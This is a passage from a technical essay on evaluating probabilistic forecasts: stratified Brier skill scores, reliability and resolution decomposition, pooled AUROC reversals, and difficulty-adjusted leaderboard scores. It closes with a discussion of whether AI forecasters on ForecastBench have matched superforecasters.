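The two skill formulas can still disagree a good deal. In a talk about the same work, Hamill and Juras give the example of two places where the forecast was a 5% chance of heavy rain and none fell. Heavy rain normally has a 5% chance at place A and a 25% chance at place B, so skill is 0 at A and 0.96 at B. The average of the two skills is 0.48, but the ratio of averages is 0.923. They differ because the base-rate forecast has a squared error of 0.0025 at A and 0.0625 at B, so B counts 25 times as much in the ratio of averages.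 In general, the ratio of averages weights each stratum's skill by its uncertainty as well as its size.

The mix of events also affects the scores of real forecasts. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of rain forecasts for the United States with the equitable threat score, a measure of yes/no forecasts based on hits beyond those expected by chance. The score was about 0.415 when they pooled the whole country, but about 0.28 when they scored six groups of locations with similar rainfall separately and averaged the results. The forecasts did better where heavy rain was common, and those places had the most influence on the pooled score.

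The average of ratios weights each stratum by its size, but it can be biased in small samples. If an analyst calculates a stratum's base rate from the same ten outcomes that are being scored, the reference forecast's Brier score comes out 10% too low on average, and the model looks worse than it is. Taking a ratio adds another bias. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, considers two equally good forecasters whose errors follow a normal distribution. With $N$ cases, the average skill of one relative to the other is $-2/(N-2)$ instead of zero, which is −11% with 20 cases. Wheatcroft recommends reporting the plain difference between the two scores, which has no such bias. This is good advice when both models answered the same questions, but plain differences still depend on the mix of events.

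Hamill and Juras also suggest redefining the event so that every stratum has the same base rate, for example by asking whether the temperature will exceed each island's own median. They admit that this may not answer the researcher's original question. They also recommend a quick check, before scoring any model, that the chosen method gives a base-rate forecast a skill of zero.

### Resolution between strata and within them

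Pooled resolution combines two abilities. One is telling the strata apart, and the other is telling cases apart within a stratum. Separating them takes one more step in the derivation by Siegert, which compared a model's Brier score with the scores of recalibrated forecasts and of the overall base rate. Add a forecaster who states the base rate of each stratum. That forecaster's score, $B_{\text{strata}}=\sum_s w_s b_s(1-b_s)$, goes between the other two reference scores:

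$$\mathrm{RES} = (B_{\text{base}}-B_{\text{strata}}) + (B_{\text{strata}}-B_{\text{recal}}) = \underbrace{\sum_s w_s(b_s-b)^2}_{\text{between strata}} + \underbrace{\sum_s w_s\,\mathrm{RES}_s}_{\text{within strata}}.$$

On the two islands, the within-strata part is zero and all the resolution lies between strata.

The formula is exact if the model never uses the same probability in two strata. If it does, the ordinary decomposition merges cases that have different observed frequencies, and pooled reliability and resolution both come out too low by the same amount. Suppose 80% of questions have a base rate of 10% and the rest have a base rate of 50%, so the overall rate is 18%. A model that always states 18% has a pooled reliability of 0, which is a perfect score. But its forecasts are 8 points too high in the 10% stratum and 32 points too low in the 50% stratum. Calculating reliability within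 each stratum and averaging, weighted by number of questions, gives 0.0256.

### Two identical models on different mixes

Models C and D behave the same way on each kind of question, but rare events make up 80% of C's test set and 20% of D's, with toss-ups making up the rest. On rare events, which have a base rate of 10%, both models assign a probability of 5% to three quarters of the cases and 25% to the others, and the events happen at those rates. On toss-ups, which have a base rate of 50%, they assign 30% to half the cases and 70% to the other half. Those events happen 40% and 60% of the time, so the models are overconfident on toss-ups. Both models have a Brier score of 0.0825 on rare events and 0.25 on toss-ups.

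| | C: 80% rare events | D: 20% rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Overall base rate | 18% | 42% |
| Brier score | 0.1160 | 0.2165 |
| Reliability | 0.0020 | 0.0080 |
| Resolution between strata | 0.0256 | 0.0256 |
| Resolution within strata | 0.0080 | 0.0095 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1476 | 0.2436 |
| Pooled skill | 0.214 | 0.111 |
| Pooled AUROC | 0.80 | 0.70 |

C scores better than D on almost every line. Its reliability term is a quarter of D's, and its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.02 against D's 0.08, but only because D was given four times as many of the questions on which both models are overconfident. Most of the resolution comes from distinguishing rare events from toss-ups, and within the strata D has slightly more resolution than C.

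Stratified skill scores reduce the gap between C and D but don't close it. The ratio of averages gives C a skill of 0.049 and D a skill of 0.007, and the average of ratios gives 0.067 and 0.017. Both formulas use the right reference forecast for each question, but they weight each stratum by its share of the model's own test set. Both models have a skill of 0.083 on rare events and zero on toss-ups, so C scores higher only because its test set has a larger share of rare events.

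The gap disappears only when the analyst weights models C and D by the same shares $w_s$ instead of their own. With half rare events and half toss-ups, each model has a Brier score of 0.166, a reliability of 0.005 and a skill of 0.022 by the ratio of averages. A different common mix would change these numbers, but C and D would still tie.

If one model is better on rare events and the other on toss-ups, the choice of mix can decide which gets the better overall score. The analyst should therefore choose a mix that matches the intended use before looking at the scores. Weighting also requires both models to have answered enough questions in every stratum. Suppose D answered 100 questions, 20 of them about rare events. Weighting D to C's mix puts 80% of the weight on those 20 questions. If scores vary equally in both strata, the result is about as noisy as an evenly weighted average of 31 questions.

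Medical statisticians face the same problem when they test a diagnostic model on patients from a new hospital. De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues, in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2020*, propose standardizing AUROC to separate a change in the patients from a fault in the model. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* takes another approach, calculating the AUROC the model would have in the new group if its probabilities were correct and comparing it with the observed value. For C and D on the toss-ups, correct forecasts of 30% and 70% would give an AUROC of 0.70, but the observed value is 0.60. On the rare events, the expected and observed values are both 0.71. The fault is therefore in the toss-ups, whichever test set the analyst looks at.

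Weighting can correct only for the strata the analyst has defined. If C's rare events were easier to predict than D's, the comparison would still be unfair, which is why some leaderboards adjust for the difficulty of each question instead. The mix of events can matter more than the choice of model. In the prediction-market study by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.102 on geopolitics (only 34 questions) and 0.205 on sports, while the overall scores of the four Claude models differed by at most 0.009.

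### Rare events against coin flips

Even when two models answer the same questions, the mix of events determines which of their strengths counts most. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a base rate of 5% and 50 with a base rate of 50%. One forecaster predicts the 5% questions perfectly but can only answer 50% on the others. Another knows only the base rate of the 5% questions but lowers the Brier score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15. The other columns below follow from their numbers.

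| | Brier score, rare events | Brier score, coin flips | Average Brier score | Skill, ratio of averages | Skill, average of ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect on rare events | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Better on coin flips | 0.0475 | 0.15 | 0.099 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

The forecaster with a partial advantage on coin flips gets a better average Brier score than the one with perfect foresight about rare events. This is because the most anyone can gain on a question with base rate $b$ is $b(1-b)$, which is 0.25 for a coin flip and 0.0475 for a 5% event. The ratio of averages ranks the two forecasters the same way, because its denominator is the same for both. The average of ratios reverses the ranking because it divides each stratum's score by that stratum's uncertainty, so a squared error on a 5% event counts about five times as much as one on a coin flip.

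Paleka and colleagues conclude that no amount of skill on very rare events can make up for failing to tell 40% events from 60% events, which is true only if the rare events have a base rate below about 1%. Telling 40% from 60% improves the Brier score by 0.01, and perfect foresight about 5% events improves it by almost five times as much. In their example, the second forecaster wins because of a much larger gain on the coin flips, equivalent to correctly sorting them into events with an 82% chance and events with an 18% chance. With those forecasts, the two forecasters would be nearly level on the logarithmic score, at 0.347 and 0.338.

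Which ranking to use depends on the purpose. Someone who bets equal sums on even-odds contests would want the forecaster who is better at predicting those, while an insurer or a public health agency might care far more about rare events. Publishing the score for each stratum lets readers choose the forecaster that suits their purpose.

### When AUROC rankings reverse

AUROC might seem safe from all this because changing the proportion of events and non-events within one stratum leaves it unchanged. But pooling strata adds comparisons between them. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on bias in medical machine learning, writes out the sum for two groups. For any number of strata it is

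$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \sum_s\sum_t u_s\,v_t\,A_{st},$$

where $u_s$ is the share of all events that fall in stratum $s$, $v_t$ is the share of all non-events in stratum $t$, and $A_{st}$ is the probability that an event from $s$ has a higher forecast than a non-event from $t$, with ties counting one half.

C's pooled AUROC is 0.80, higher than its AUROC on either rare events (0.71) or toss-ups (0.60). In 49% of the event/non-event pairs that AUROC compares, the event comes from the toss-ups and the non-event comes from the rare-event questions. C ranks all of these pairs correctly because its lowest forecast for a toss-up is 30% and its highest for a rare event is 25%.

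Self-reports show the same pattern when a model attempts each question several times. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tested a measure of certainty based on the scores a model assigns to candidate next words or word fragments. A correct attempt had higher certainty than an incorrect one 80.1% of the time when the two came from different questions, but 58.3% of the time when they came from the same question. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, close to the first figure, because about 99% of the pairs came from different questions. The measure was therefore much better at identifying which questions the model could answer than at identifying the correct attempt at a given question.

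Pooling can also make a good ranking look poor if a model orders cases well within each group but puts the groups in the wrong order (*Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, 2025). In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) construct an extreme case with three groups. Method A separates the two outcomes perfectly in each group, but its scores mostly reflect group membership. Method B has an AUROC of 0.708 whatever the mix. A beats B with an AUROC of 0.75 when any two groups are present in equal numbers, but falls to 0.667 and loses when all three are. Comparing the methods on every group and every pair of groups would not have revealed that B wins on all three together.

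They also looked for reversals in real data, using 35 methods for measuring how uncertain a language model was about the same 11,019 answers to four sets of questions. On the half of the data held back for confirmation, one method beat another on all four sets in 239 comparisons. In 66 of these, some mix of the four sets would have made the losing method win. The number depends on how the answers are marked. Of 62 such reversals found in the other half of the data, only 13 held up on the confirmation data under all three ways of deciding whether an answer was correct. In a test of an image classifier on four families of distorted pictures, one method won in every family in 15 comparisons, and in all 15 the same method also won under every mix.

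Movahhedrad and colleagues could remove all 66 reversals by converting each method's scores to ranks within each set of questions. But if a model is rightly less confident about mathematics than about trivia, ranking its answers within each subject erases that difference, and averaging the AUROCs of the separate sets ignores it. This is fine if people will only compare answers on the same subject. Pooled AUROC is a poor guide for that purpose, and *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) gives pooled results only for completeness. However, a company that wants to send the least certain tenth of all answers to human reviewers needs scores that it can compare across subjects.

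### Rewording the questions

A question writer can create strata by changing the wording. Suppose 10% of 100 questions of the form "Will X happen?" come out "yes", and a model states 10% for all of them. Its Brier score is 0.09, and its reliability and resolution are both 0. The writer then rewords half of the questions, including half of those with the answer "yes", as "Will X fail to happen?". A consistent model states 90% for these, and 90% of them come out "yes". The two groups of questions now match the two islands, with $p$ at 90%. The overall base rate is 50%, uncertainty has risen from 0.09 to 0.25, and resolution has risen from 0 to 0.16. The Brier score is still 0.09, but skill relative to the base rate has risen from zero to 64%, and AUROC from 0.5 to 0.9.

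Rewording can change reliability too. Suppose a model states 30% for one group of events, of which 40% happen, and 70% for another group of the same size, of which 80% happen. Its forecasts are ten points too low in both groups, so its reliability term is 0.01. If someone negates every question in the second group, the model states 30% for those as well, and 20% of them come out "yes". Across both groups, 30% now come out "yes", which matches the model's forecast. The model is now perfectly calibrated by Murphy's formula, although its beliefs and its Brier score of 0.21 have not changed.

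Merkle and Hartman faced this problem in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. The questions covered elections, wars, disease outbreaks and financial markets, and some had up to five possible answers. No answer was the natural choice for "alternative A" in every question. Sorting answers by whether the status quo would continue doesn't work for questions about quantities, so Merkle and Hartman instead shuffled the answer labels at random for each question and decomposed the Brier score. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the components. To give every question the same number of answers, they added answers with a probability of zero to those with fewer than five. Neither the shuffling nor the added answers change the Brier score itself.

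The method was applied to four forecasting systems that had updated their forecasts daily on 76 questions. The Brier scores here add up the squared errors for all possible answers, so they range from 0 to 2.

| | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | System 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.198 | 0.149 | 0.138 | 0.136 |
| Resolution | 0.607 | 0.597 | 0.573 | 0.553 |
| Uncertainty | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.769 |
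| Brier score | 0.359 | 0.321 | 0.334 | 0.351 |

The systems' order on reliability is the exact reverse of their order on resolution. System 4 was the best calibrated but came third overall, while System 1 had the most resolution and came last. System 2 came first overall, although it wasn't the best on either component. The 90% interval for its lead over System 3 in resolution was 0.003 to 0.050, but that interval reflects only the shuffling of labels. The real uncertainty is larger because chance also affected which 76 questions were included.

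Shuffling makes the components independent of how the questions were worded, but it also changes what they measure. Merkle and Hartman note that the base rate becomes artificial and tends towards 50% if all questions have two answers. In the example with 100 questions, the model that always states 10% would get a resolution of about 0.16, because shuffling negates about half of the questions. Shuffling also hides any general lean towards "yes" or "no". The model that is ten points too low on everything would appear almost perfectly calibrated, because its errors cancel once half of each group is negated. When questions have a natural "yes", such as a change from the status quo, it is better to keep that wording and report the base rate.

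### Should knowing the base rate earn credit?

Hamill and Juras expected critics to defend pooled scores as merely using a different climate as their reference. In their talk, they answer that one can calculate skill this way but shouldn't, because the local climate is a hidden variable that explains much of the result. Readers will therefore see skill where there is none and find it harder to tell which of two models is better.

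This is convincing for weather, because everyone on the warm island knows that it is warm, and a forecast has to offer more than that to be useful. But AI forecasters usually have to estimate the base rate themselves, for example when asked whether a minister will resign by Friday, and a good estimate is useful on its own to a reader who doesn't know the base rate.

What counts as skill therefore depends on what the reader would use in place of the model. A trader who already has historical frequencies for each type of question should look at skill within strata, while a reader without them should look at pooled skill on a mix of questions like the ones they expect to ask. In either case, the models being compared need to be tested on the same mix. The between-strata term $\sum_s w_s(b_s-b)^2$ contains no forecasts, so two models can differ on it only if their test sets differ.

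The line between base-rate knowledge and other skill also depends on how finely the analyst divides the questions. C and D have a skill of 8.3% on rare events because they can tell the 5% cases from the 25% cases. If, for example, the 5% cases were questions about resignations and the 25% cases were questions about court rulings, an analyst could put them in separate strata, and the models' skill within strata would fall to zero without any change in their forecasts. With only one question per stratum, no forecaster could show any skill. Analysts should therefore define the strata before they see the forecasts, using only information that a person without the model would have had.

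## Can models that answered different questions be ranked fairly?

Scoring by strata requires every model to have answered enough questions of each kind. Public leaderboards seldom meet this requirement, because new models keep arriving and cannot forecast events that are already over. The usual solution is to estimate each question's difficulty and subtract it from the scores.

### When both models answered the same questions

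With shared questions no adjustment is needed. Write $s_{im}$ for the squared error of model $m$ on question $i$, take the difference between two models on each question, and average the differences. The result is simply the gap between their Brier scores, but it is much less noisy than a gap between scores from separate question sets. A surprising outcome hurts both models, so most of its effect cancels. If the two models' errors have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ and correlation $\rho$, then the average difference over $N$ questions has variance

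$$\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{N}.$$

If two models' question scores each have a standard deviation of 0.2 and have a correlation of 0.9, testing both models on the same 100 questions gives a standard error of 0.009 for the difference between their mean scores. Testing each model on a separate 100 questions from the same pool gives a standard error of 0.028. Each model would need to answer 1,000 questions to reduce that to 0.009.

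Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, gives a real case. (This is the computer scientist Kevin Murphy, not the Murphy of the decomposition.) The paper compares a new forecasting system, BLF, with rivals on two rounds of ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute that poses fresh questions every two weeks. Its scores use the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

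$$\mathrm{BI} = 100\times\bigl(1-\sqrt{\mathrm{BS}}\bigr),$$

so that perfect foresight scores 100 and a constant 50% scores 50. BLF scored 73.3 on both rounds together, and xAI's Grok 4.20, which entered only one of them, scored 70.5. In the round that both entered, BLF scored 71.9. Half of the 2.8-point gap therefore came from the round that Grok had missed. For the other half, Murphy used a paired bootstrap, which draws questions at random thousands of times and scores both models on each draw. It gave a p-value of 0.51, so chance could easily explain the rest. Since questions account for most of the variation in these scores, pairing is worth the trouble.

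It is tempting to improve on a plain Brier score by measuring each model against the market price, so that a model earns credit only for what it adds. On shared questions this can't change the ranking. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, gives the proof, which is one line. Let $c_i$ be the market's squared error on question $i$, or any other number that is the same for every model. Then

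$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - s_{im}) = \bar c - \mathrm{BS}_m.$$

Every model's score moves by the same $\bar c$, so their ranking doesn't change. Vaticinus, which develops forecasting systems, checked this on 25 rounds of ForecastBench, and the constants agreed to about sixteen decimal places. Dividing each question's score by a number specific to that question can change the ranking, because it gives some questions more weight than others.

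The square root in the Brier Index also leaves the ranking unchanged if it is taken after averaging. But Kevin Murphy points out that averaging the indices of two question types can rank models differently from averaging their Brier scores. Suppose one model has Brier scores of 0.04 and 0.16 on the two types, and another has 0.0961 on both. The second model has the better average Brier score (0.0961 against 0.10) but the worse average index (69 against 70). ForecastBench seems to average the Brier scores before taking the square root. In April 2026, it gave a group of expert human forecasters an index of 63.9 on one question type, 80.3 on the other and 70.9 overall. Averaging the two indices would have given 72.1.

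(The index has one technical flaw. Kučinskas and colleagues first called it strictly proper, and the Forecasting Research Institute withdrew this after a reader objected. With a single question the index is just 100 minus the absolute error in percentage points, so someone who believes 70% does best to state 100%. The distortion fades as the number of questions grows.)

### Subtracting the difficulty of each question

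ForecastBench has two types of question. Market questions come from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Manifold, and dataset questions come from templates applied to series such as share prices or temperatures. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes the original design, in which every model had to answer all 1,000 questions in a round and people answered 200 of them. If a model skipped a question, the benchmark filled in the crowd's forecast for a market question or 50% for a dataset question. Everyone could then be ranked on raw Brier scores. The superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, beat the best model with a p-value below 0.001.

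This stopped working once later models joined. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, so the two have no questions in common. In October 2025 Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, announced a difficulty-adjusted Brier score. For a model that answered the $N_m$ questions in the set $Q_m$, it is

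$$\mathrm{ABS}_m = \frac{1}{N_m}\sum_{i\in Q_m}(s_{im}-\gamma_i)+\bar\gamma,$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the difficulty of question $i$ and $\bar\gamma$ is the average difficulty of the whole pool. Adding $\bar\gamma$ back puts the result on the scale of an ordinary Brier score.

For market questions, $\gamma_i$ is the squared error of the market itself. If $q_i$ is the price on the day forecasts were due and $y_i$ the outcome, then $\gamma_i = (q_i-y_i)^2$. Dataset questions have no market, so the benchmark estimates their difficulty from the models' own errors with a two-way fixed-effects model:

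$$s_{im} = \mu + \alpha_m + \gamma_i + \varepsilon_{im}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is how much worse than average model $m$ is, and $\varepsilon_{im}$ is whatever is left over. One can fit this equation by alternating between two averages. The procedure starts with every $\alpha_m$ at zero and sets each question's difficulty to the average error on it. It then sets each model's effect to that model's average error after subtracting the difficulties, recomputes the difficulties after subtracting the model effects, and repeats these last two steps until the values stop changing.

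Three questions are enough to compare the two methods. Model E answered questions 1 and 2, and model F answered 2 and 3.

| | Outcome | Market price (error) | E's forecast (error) | F's forecast (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | No | 10% (0.01) | 20% (0.04) | – |
| Question 2 | No | 30% (0.09) | 40% (0.16) | 30% (0.09) |
| Question 3 | Yes | 30% (0.49) | – | 40% (0.36) |

E has much the better raw score because it missed the hard question. Both adjustments reverse the order:

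| | E | F |
|---|---|---|
| Raw Brier score | 0.100 | 0.225 |
| Adjusted by the market's error | 0.247 | 0.132 |
| Adjusted by fixed effects | 0.210 | 0.140 |

In the market-based version, E's errors were on average 0.05 larger than the market's, and F's were 0.065 smaller. Adding the average difficulty of the three questions, 0.197, to each difference gives the figures in the table.

The fixed-effects gap of 0.07 is the difference between the two models on question 2. Questions 1 and 3 don't affect it, because each has only one forecast and the estimated difficulty can fit that model's error exactly. If E and F had shared no questions, fixed effects could have compared them only through other models. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters share no dataset questions, so they are compared through a chain of models that overlap with one another. Every link in the chain adds noise. It also adds bias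 if a model's forecasts get worse as its training data ages, because $\alpha_m$ is assumed to be constant. ForecastBench therefore leaves a model out of the difficulty estimates once it is more than a year past its training cutoff.

The market-based method needs no overlap, but it puts a lot of trust in the market. Kučinskas, Bastani and Karger tested the adjusted score in the benchmark's methodology report, using simulated data in which the true order of skill was known. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, quotes the rank correlations with that true order, where 1 means an identical ranking:

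| Score | Rank correlation with true skill |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer score | 0.81 |
| Absolute Brier skill score | 0.78 |
| Raw Brier score | 0.64 |

The adjustment clearly helps in these simulations, including some where questions were not equally hard for the market and the forecasters. How well it works on the real leaderboard depends on whether real forecasters behave like the simulated ones, and Dominus found a problem with that assumption, described below.

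### Peer scores and item response models

Metaculus, a forecasting site that also runs tournaments for AI bots, measures difficulty by how well the other participants did. As Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains, all its scores build on the logarithmic score, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. The peer score subtracts the other participants' average. If $p_m$ is the probability that participant $m$ gave to the actual outcome and $n$ people or bots answered,

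$$\mathrm{Peer}_m = 100\left(\ln p_m - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq m}\ln p_k\right).$$

The bracket equals $n/(n-1)$ times the gap between $\ln p_m$ and the average over all participants, including $m$. Leaving $m$ out of the average therefore only changes the scale, so if all participants answer all questions, peer scores give the same ranking as the plain logarithmic score.

When participants choose their questions, a model's peer score depends on who else answered the same ones. Suppose a model gives an event an 80% chance and the event happens. If the only two other participants said 60% and 70%, the model scores about +21. If they said 85% and 90%, it scores −9 for the same forecast. A model that is mostly compared with weak forecasters will look strong, which probably explains the lower figure in the simulation. Metaculus uses head-to-head comparisons for its model leaderboard. It also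 counts only forecasts made within a year of a model's first forecast, again because training data ages.

Item response models come from educational testing, where students often sit overlapping sets of questions. In their basic form, the chance that person $m$ gets item $i$ right is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_m-b_i)}},$$

where $\theta_m$ is ability, $b_i$ is difficulty and $a_i$ is discrimination, which measures how sharply the item separates strong from weak candidates. *An IRT forecasting model* extends the idea to probability forecasts. It estimates the forecasters' expertise and the events' properties together, since an average Brier score changes with the events that someone chooses to forecast.

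Fixed effects assume that a better model is better by the same amount on every question. Item response models drop that assumption. If two people have abilities of 1 and 0, and an item has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0, their chances of success are 73% and 50%. On a very easy item, with a difficulty of −4, their chances are 99.3% and 98.2%, so the result is little evidence of who is better. Forecasting has many such questions, whose outcomes are nearly certain. Because questions differ in how well they separate forecasters, item response models can change a ranking even when everyone answered the same questions. Prophet Arena, another forecasting benchmark, uses an item response model to give less weight to questions that hardly separate the forecasters.

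The extra flexibility requires more data. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, a set of 2025 conference slides about a test for human forecasters, reports fixing every item's discrimination at 1 when comparing two waves of the test, because stable estimates would have needed a larger sample. Difficulties stayed reasonably stable over a month, though the slides predict that they will change with circumstances. A leaderboard with new questions every two weeks has even less information for estimating each question's difficulty and discrimination.

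### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, reports the best-known result that depends on difficulty adjustment. For the first time, the leading AI entry, from the company Cassi AI, had ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute tested the top systems' overall scores against the hypothesis that the systems were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

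None of these rejects equality, but a large p-value can also mean too little data. The superforecasters had only 56 resolved market questions in April, and the 95% interval for their score ran from 76.3 to 85.8, wide enough that either side could have a sizeable lead. The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead. It added that the comparison relies on an extrapolation from 2024 that gets less reliable with time, and that scores may shift as more questions resolve.

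The objections came from Good Judgment, a company that sells the services of superforecasters. In April, its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* complained that the human forecasters faced many questions under severe time pressure and did not work in teams. It also complained that each question got about eight forecasters, while the company's smallest projects use 16 or more. In July, its *Not So Fast* called the human baseline a frozen snapshot and objected to comparing it with systems that keep improving.

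The age of the baseline would matter less if the adjustment worked perfectly, since it is meant to make forecasts from different years comparable. But the market-based version compares forecasters with the market at the time of their forecasts. If market prices have become more accurate since 2024, beating them by a given margin is harder now, and the adjustment underrates today's systems. If prices have become less accurate, it overrates them. The complaint about teams concerns which humans to compare the systems with, and no scoring method can settle that. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 announcement made the opposite complaint, that it was unfair to compare a single model with the median of a crowd, because the median tends to beat the individual forecasters. That applies less to Cassi, whose system combines several models.

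The institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. The best recent evidence comes from Metaculus, where professionals and bots forecast the same questions. Good Judgment wrote in July that the professionals had won every one of these contests by a large margin, but that was already out of date. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* put a team of the ten best bots only 1.25 points behind on 99 shared questions, with a 95% interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. In the summer round, which Wilson describes, the professionals led by 0.26 points (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points.

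Paired data on current forecasts are better evidence than an extrapolation from 2024, and they also suggest that the best teams on both sides are about equally good. But Metaculus used different questions and different human forecasters, so its results can't confirm the ForecastBench ranking.

### How far copying the market gets a model

For its tournament leaderboard, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with these prices. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. At the time, GPT-4.5 ranked first among AI entries on market questions, ahead of several newer ones.

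Dominus worked out what pure copying would score. In August 2026, the average squared error of the price on the due date was 0.0769. The older price that forecasters saw was less accurate by 0.0076, so copying it would give an adjusted Brier score of 0.0845 and an index of

$$100\times\bigl(1-\sqrt{0.0845}\bigr)\approx 70.9.$$

Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than copying the market price would. The superforecasters scored 4.7 points above that baseline, and Cassi scored 5.7 points above it. The benchmark's own models, which answer from a simple prompt, scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have scored higher by repeating the price.

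In a stricter test of 527 sets of forecasts, Dominus reports that 442 did significantly worse than the price they were shown and none did significantly better, after correcting for the number of tests. The count of 442 is a little unfair because the test uses adjusted scores, which compare each forecast with the price on the due date, ten days newer than the price in the prompt. Someone who copied the supplied price would have an expected loss of 0.0076 and might well be counted as significantly worse, although entrants with web access could have looked up the newer price. The newer price also makes beating this benchmark more impressive than Dominus suggests. The superforecasters beat it by 0.0173 and Cassi by 0.0220, with p-values of 0.017 and 0.004 if one tests only those two, which were already at the centre of the dispute.

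A good forecaster and a good market will often agree, so a forecast close to the price isn't proof of copying. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some of their written explanations mention them. It is more useful to measure how much a forecast adds for someone who already knows the price. Vaticinus did this by predicting the outcomes from the price alone, then from the price and the forecast together, and recording how much the fit improved on a logarithmic scale. After a correction for small samples, forecasts from frontier models tested between 2024 and 2026 improved the fit by about 0.001. Forecasts from the superforecasters improved it by about 0.09.

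The difference is striking, but the human figure comes from a single round with 23 superforecasters and 56 questions. The main group of models also did not include systems that do their own research, such as Cassi's, and Vaticinus found a slightly higher figure for externally submitted systems of this kind. Added information works for comparing large groups of forecasts, but it is far too noisy to replace the Brier score for ranking individual models. When Vaticinus split the questions at random into two halves and ranked the models on each, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.87 for the Brier score and only 0.09 for added information.

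### The published score can move while the forecasts stay fixed

Between 9 April and 10 August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts since 2024. Their errors were still 0.0173 smaller on average than the market's. What had changed was $\bar\gamma$, the average difficulty of the pool, which rose from 0.056 to 0.077 as new questions resolved:

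$$100\bigl(1-\sqrt{0.0561-0.0173}\bigr)\approx 80.3,\qquad 100\bigl(1-\sqrt{0.0769-0.0173}\bigr)\approx 75.6.$$

On any one day $\bar\gamma$ is the same for everyone, so it doesn't affect the ranking. But it makes scores from different dates incomparable, and it distorts percentage differences even on a single date. In April, Good Judgment calculated that the best AI system's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters', from adjusted Brier scores of 0.059 and 0.039. With August's $\bar\gamma$, the same forecasts would have scored about 0.079 and 0.060, making the AI system's error only about a third larger. The absolute gap is the meaningful comparison, because it is about 0.02 in both cases.

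The choice of scale also affects predictions of when AI will match superforecasters. In early 2026, Kučinskas and colleagues extended a straight line through the best models' Brier scores and projected parity in March 2027. A straight line through the index gave May 2027. Well before either date, the institute announced that AI had likely reached parity.

A more serious problem is that the adjustment can favour models that happened to get hard questions, or easy ones. Suppose a model's error rises by $\lambda$ for each unit of market difficulty, so that $s_{im}=k_m+\lambda\gamma_i$ on average. If $\bar\gamma_m$ is the average difficulty of the questions that this model answered, its adjusted score is

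$$\mathrm{ABS}_m = k_m-(1-\lambda)\,\bar\gamma_m+\bar\gamma.$$

The model's own question set stops affecting its adjusted score only if $\lambda=1$. A forecaster who always says 50% has an error of 0.25 whatever the market does, so $\lambda=0$. In the example with three questions, that forecaster would have an adjusted score of 0.397 on E's two questions and 0.157 on F's.

Dominus estimated $\lambda$ at 0.674 from 423,396 forecasts on ForecastBench. When the market's error rises by one unit, the average forecaster's rises by only about two thirds of a unit, so anyone who was given harder questions gets a better adjusted score. Sorting questions by price showed the same effect. Forecasters did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%, and the difference between the extreme groups was 0.035, twice the superforecasters' lead over the market.

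This could matter for the human comparison, because the superforecasters' questions were harder for the market, whose Brier score was 0.1003 on them and 0.0769 on the whole pool. If $\lambda$ is 0.674, the harder questions would account for 0.326 × 0.0234, or about 0.008, of the superforecasters' lead of 0.0173. But the estimate of $\lambda$ comes mostly from forecasters who do worse than the market. Among the 90 entries that beat the market or couldn't be told apart from it, the difference between the extreme price groups was only 0.013. When Dominus used these entries to reweight the superforecasters' questions, their lead rose slightly, to 0.0179.

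The second calculation uses a better comparison group, but it corrects only for the questions' market prices, not for how often outcomes went against the market. Such outcomes favor forecasters who were more cautious than the market price, and 57 questions are too few for this effect to average out. The superforecasters' lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354.

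### Adjusted scores say nothing separate about calibration

Even a perfect difficulty adjustment would rank models only on overall accuracy. On the questions that a model answered, the market's Brier score splits into reliability, resolution and uncertainty just as the model's does. Uncertainty is the same for both and cancels:

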